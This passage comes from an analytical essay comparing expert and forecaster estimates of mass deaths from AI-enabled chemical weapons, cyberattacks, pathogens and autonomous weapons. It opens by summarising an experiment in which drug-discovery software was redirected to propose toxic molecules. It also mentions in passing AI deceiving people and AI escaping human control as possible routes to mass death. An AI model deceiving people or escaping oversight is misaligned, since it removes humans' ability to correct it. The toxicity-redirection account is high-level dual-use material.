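AI might also help someone make a chemical weapon. The best-known demonstration predates ChatGPT. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment they had prepared for a Swiss conference on the misuse of science. Drug companies use software that proposes new molecules and avoids those likely to be toxic. Urbina's team had its software look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many compounds nobody had described before.

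The team made none of the molecules. The software had only predicted that they would be toxic, and some of the new ones might be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. More importantly, attackers have never lacked options, since chemists have known for decades of substances that kill in tiny amounts. New molecules might help a state evade export controls that rely on lists of known chemicals, but they would be of little use to a terrorist who can't make the known ones.

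Turning a molecular design into a weapon requires controlled ingredients, specialised equipment and work that can easily kill the person doing it. Aum Shinrikyo built its own nerve gas factory, yet its Tokyo subway attack and an earlier one killed only 21 people in total. Most published trials of AI assistance concern biology, so there is less evidence about how much a chatbot would help a chemist.

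### Why poison kills fewer people than infection

Unlike an infection, a chemical agent becomes weaker as it spreads. To kill ten times as many people, an attacker generally needs at least ten times as much, delivered to the right places in suitable weather. During the First World War, armies used roughly 124,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and killed about 90,000 people, or one person per 1.4 tonnes. Soldiers had masks for much of that war and later agents are far deadlier, so the ratio can't be used to estimate deaths from an attack on an unprepared city. But even the Iraqi air force's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, which used such agents on civilians, killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people.

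The Nazis killed more than two million people with gas, but they had first imprisoned their victims in camps. A regime with that much power over people doesn't need a better poison, so AI would add little to its ability to kill them.

International controls are also stronger for chemical weapons than for biological ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans them and provides for inspections of chemical plants. Syria joined in 2013 and still used chemical weapons afterwards. But a government secretly making hundreds of tonnes of them would have much more to hide than a laboratory growing a virus.

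### How the two routes compare

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Dozens of deaths estimated so far. Months without power could kill hundreds of thousands | Thousands in a single attack on a town |
| Actors | Criminals and states can break in, but probably only a few states could keep a large grid down | Small groups can make small amounts. Attacks that killed thousands have needed armed forces |
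| Readiness | AI agents already carry out break-ins, with no known deaths | The weapons are a century old, and AI has mainly added predictions |
| Barriers | Repairs, backups and manual controls, which are weakest where equipment is old | Ingredients, danger to the maker, delivery and inspections |

AI has changed cyberattacks far more than chemical weapons, but mostly by making break-ins faster and cheaper. To kill thousands of people, a break-in would have to cause damage that can't be repaired quickly. The war in Ukraine suggests that this is difficult. Russia has some of the world's most capable hackers, yet since October 2022 it has relied mainly on missiles and drones to black out Ukrainian cities, because the transformers they destroy can't be quickly put back into service.

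A cyberattack would probably be deadliest alongside such bombing, because engineers would already be overwhelmed and hospitals full. China-linked hackers have hidden in American infrastructure for years, and US officials fear they would use that access in a war over Taiwan. Hackers who took over a drone fleet or disrupted nuclear command and control could cause many more deaths, though the direct cause would be the drones or nuclear weapons.

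## How experts and forecasters rank the routes

There are too few past cases to calculate the chance that AI will help to kill a million people, so researchers have asked experts and experienced forecasters for estimates. These range from one in ten thousand to one in five, largely because each survey defines a catastrophe differently.

### The Delphi study

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the largest recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and published it in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

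Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies take no new precautions ("business as usual") and once assuming that they take practical, affordable ones.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With practical mitigation |
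|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deceiving people, hacking and designing weapons, whether people misuse them or the AI does harm by itself. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states release unsafe systems because they are racing one another. "Power centralization" means whoever controls powerful AI gains too much wealth and influence.

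The confidence intervals overlap so much that the order of these four risks means little. The experts also disagreed strongly about how likely a catastrophe is, which the averages don't show. For example, if a fifth of them had answered 70 percent and the rest 9 percent, the average would be about 21 percent, even though no expert gave that answer.

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that worried them most. The category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent of the experts chose it.

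### Why the 21 percent is not a chance of a million deaths

The category "weapons and cyberattacks" groups autonomous weapons with malware and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so an expert who feared only drones could have given the same answer as one who feared only a pandemic. The researchers acknowledge that the category ranges from national autonomous weapons programmes to lone attackers with ordinary AI tools. They didn't divide it because the survey was already long, and the supplementary material has no separate figures.

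The paper prints five of the experts' comments on this category, which the researchers chose partly because they were representative. Four are about cyberattacks, and the fifth mentions biological and chemical tools only in passing. None includes an estimate of how many people drones or pathogens might kill.

The other difficulty is that the scale covers ten kinds of harm, and more than a million deaths is only one way to reach its top level, "catastrophic". Financial losses of $100 billion, a power failure across several countries or a "total surveillance state" would also qualify. One expert put the catastrophic level of economic damage at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years, and wrote that cyberattacks already do more damage than that. Anyone who reasoned this way could give a catastrophe a very high probability without expecting any deaths.

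The figures for other risks confirm that the experts weren't thinking only of deaths. Assuming practical mitigation, they gave environmental harm from AI a 12 percent chance of being catastrophic, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, but few of them can have thought data centres were as likely as weapons to kill a million people by 2030.

Some press coverage obscured this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with one-in-five odds of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities, or doing mass harm "that could kill millions", and gives the full definition only further down. The research team's own summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists deaths, financial losses and other harms as alternatives. The experts therefore saw, on average, about a one-in-five chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause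 at least one of several extreme harms.

Axios also used the study to support AI leaders' fears of a pathogen. It cited a 12 percent chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from weapons. Neither figure is for pathogens alone. The two also can't be added, because the researchers say AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

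The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a far stricter threshold, counting an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Covid-19's official death toll is less than 1 percent of that.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. These are 60 to 2,100 times lower than the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks. The two results are compatible because the Delphi figure is for a loss of $100 billion, which is much easier to cause than the 800 million deaths that counted as a catastrophe in the tournament.

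Estimates for a longer period are higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 9 percent.

The superforecasters' ranking of causes depended on the death toll. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4 percent against 2.13 percent). They reversed the order for human extinction, giving AI 0.38 percent, nuclear war 0.074 percent and engineered pathogens 0.01 percent. These figures don't rank the routes to mass death from AI, because the nuclear estimates include any nuclear war, whether or not AI helped start it, and the AI estimates cover every way that AI might kill.

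Superforecasters considered nuclear war seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord put the danger from nuclear war at about a thirtieth of that from engineered pathogens, though he was estimating existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Their estimates of the relative danger differ more than two hundredfold. The tournament's participants didn't debate this comparison, because the organisers worried about spreading dangerous ideas and asked about engineered pathogens only in a separate survey.

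The tournament's organisers paid participants for convincing arguments and hoped that experts and superforecasters would reach common estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups did not, and the institute found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

The institute's later study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) addresses more directly how much AI adds to the risk. It surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4 percent if there were also compulsory DNA screening and stronger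 safeguards on AI models. AI had already matched the virologists on the test, though most specialists did not expect this until after 2030.

At 1.5 percent a year, the chance over five years is about 7 percent. The chance of a million deaths must be lower, since the study's threshold is 100,000. The institute doesn't appear to have published a comparable estimate for autonomous weapons.

### Forecasts of a million deaths

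Samotsvety, a small group with a strong record in forecasting contests, asked how likely various causes were to directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten (Samotsvety, 2024). This question is the best match for the threshold of one million deaths.

| Cause | Combined estimate | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18–40% |
| World war | 12% | 5–40% |
| AI | 10% | 1–40% |
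| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% |

An event counts in every row that fits it. For example, a country's use of an AI-designed pathogen in a world war would count in all four.

Biological weapons of every kind, with or without AI, come to 2.2 percent, so under this rule they can explain at most about a fifth of the 10 percent for AI. These forecasters therefore seem to expect most mass deaths from AI to come from something else, such as a war or an AI that escapes human control. The inference is rough, because only three forecasters gave a number for biological weapons and six gave one for AI, and a separate heading covers biological and chemical accidents.

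The result is stronger evidence for war as a route to mass death than for autonomous weapons. Much of the 23 percent comes from a possible war over Taiwan, which could kill a million people with ordinary missiles and shells. The estimate for AI also depends heavily on how powerful AI becomes. One forecaster saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within ten years. That forecaster put the chance of a million deaths at 70 percent if it arrives and 20 percent if it doesn't, or 40 percent overall (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). Another forecaster's overall estimate was 1 percent.

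A 10 percent chance over ten years is about 5 percent over five, assuming a constant yearly rate. That is a quarter of the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks, even though the 5 percent covers every way AI might kill a million people.

### Metaculus on autonomous killing

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has asked directly about autonomous weapons, though about events with far lower death tolls. Its question *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* attracted 124 forecasters, whose combined estimate was 38 percent after the question closed. It resolved "no" in January 2025, according to Founders Pledge.

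That result is weak evidence about the forecasters' skill, since an event with a 38 percent chance fails to happen 62 percent of the time. Secrecy also makes such questions hard to judge. Ukraine reportedly tested fully autonomous drones in mid-2024, but the test became public only in June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal. That was 17 months after the question resolved. An attack on whoever happened to be at the front probably wouldn't count as an assassination, but a killing that did count could have stayed secret for just as long.

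*Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, a forecasting question by a user called Wombat, has a 2035 deadline. The combined estimate was 68 percent in late 2024, 80 percent about a year later, and 75 percent when Founders Pledge checked it in 2026. The forecast is better evidence about terrorism and repression than about mass death, because 50 deaths is a twentieth of the number that counts as a mass-casualty event, and the question excludes wars, where autonomous weapons are most likely to kill people.

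Metaculus (2025) asked when a G-20 country would first field lethal AI weapons with no human in the loop, and the median answer from 17 forecasters was May 2031. The answer depends on whether a few trials count as fielding a weapon, because Russia, a G-20 member, probably used such a drone against the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Forecasters expect little help from a treaty. In Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition* (2021), they gave a 5 percent chance that the United States would sign a ban on these weapons before 2031, down from 11 percent about a year earlier.

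The Delphi researchers argue that their figures agree with forecasting websites to within a factor of ten. In support, they cite the Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which stood at 25 percent for at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. But a weapon that kills its intended targets hasn't malfunctioned, so this forecast can't confirm an estimate about weapons. The threshold also matters a lot, since the estimate was 80 percent when Metaculus asked about 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage instead.

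### Why the published rankings disagree

*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report by Martin hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, ranks war first among the ways people could misuse very advanced AI. Martin argues that new technologies have often proved destructive in wars, that several destabilising ones look feasible soon, and that it is easy to see how a war could grow into a catastrophe. He rates war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility. He considers a worldwide dictatorship less plausible than war, and a gradual decay of society more plausible but less severe.

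Martin's "war" category covers more than drones. In his main example, China invades Taiwan and the two sides fight with drone swarms, new nuclear weapons and lethal bioweapons. He sorts weapons by the setting in which people use them, so an engineered pathogen counts as war if an army releases it and as decay if terrorists do. Among the weapons themselves, he ranks bioweapons and cyberattacks ahead of autonomous drones in the near term, because the first two depend mostly on software and can spread easily to new users.

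Among new kinds of weapon, 80,000 Hours worries most about bioweapons, since a pathogen can spread unnoticed and an engineered one could be deadlier than any natural disease. It discusses war between great powers separately, giving it a one-in-three chance before 2050, and is unsure whether AI makes such a war much more likely in the short term. Its ranking is therefore compatible with Martin's, because a war fought with engineered pathogens would support both.

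80,000 Hours also cites a 2023 survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers felt substantial or extreme concern that AI would help dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. The same share felt that level of concern about rulers using AI to control their populations. The survey presented 1,345 researchers with eleven scenarios, none of which was about armies using autonomous weapons, so it can't show that researchers fear pathogens more than those weapons. Researchers could also have been concerned about a scenario because they thought it was likely or because they thought it would be terrible.

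Founders Pledge argues that autonomous weapons deserve attention and money, mainly because killing is getting cheaper, war is getting faster, and cheap killing could spread beyond the battlefield. It doesn't claim that these weapons are deadlier than pathogens.

The AI leaders who spoke privately to Axios were the clearest in naming pathogens as their top worry. They fear that someone will use an advanced model to make a pathogen before governments and companies have good ways to detect and stop it. But Axios asked which risk worried them most, and people can reasonably worry most about something they consider unlikely. Their answer is about the worst case, while Metaculus users estimated how soon autonomous weapons will kill a few dozen people.

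### What may bias the estimates

The Delphi researchers warn that their experts rated their own specialities, which they may be especially worried about, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Few panel members were likely to know about secret weapons programmes. Of the 227 experts who named their type of employer, 12 worked in government. In the 2022 tournament, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI and engineered pandemics as leading threats.

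AI company leaders may think most about dangers they can reduce. A company can test whether its chatbot helps with a pathogen and train it to refuse, but it cannot control the small image-recognition program in a Russian drone. Several companies also sell to armed forces, and it is easier to warn about terrorists than about a customer. The leaders' silence about autonomous weapons is therefore weak evidence that those weapons are safer, though they may still be right about pathogens.

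Founders Pledge has a similar reason to emphasise war, since it has paid for talks on military AI between American and Chinese representatives and asks donors to support more of this work.

Vivid stories can also distort estimates. The Metaculus question about "slaughterbots" takes its name from the 2017 film, and Martin illustrates each danger with an invented disaster. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true but often easier to believe. In a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a break in relations between Washington and Moscow for any reason. A similar group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave a higher number. People may underestimate a slow rise in the chance of nuclear war because it makes a less vivid story than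 a pathogen or a drone swarm.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 percent when researchers asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds. Wording probably affects specialists less, but nobody knows how much less.

In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war, so each estimate partly reflects how worried that person is in general. Comparing one person's answers on different dangers would largely cancel this out. The Delphi averages can't be compared cleanly because a different set of experts rated each risk.

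No one has a track record of forecasting mass death from AI. The tournament tried to compensate for this by rewarding participants for predicting what the others would say, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of every danger. But being good at predicting other people's opinions doesn't guarantee being right about the world. Superforecasters have an excellent record on politics and economics over a year or two, yet they badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 percent.
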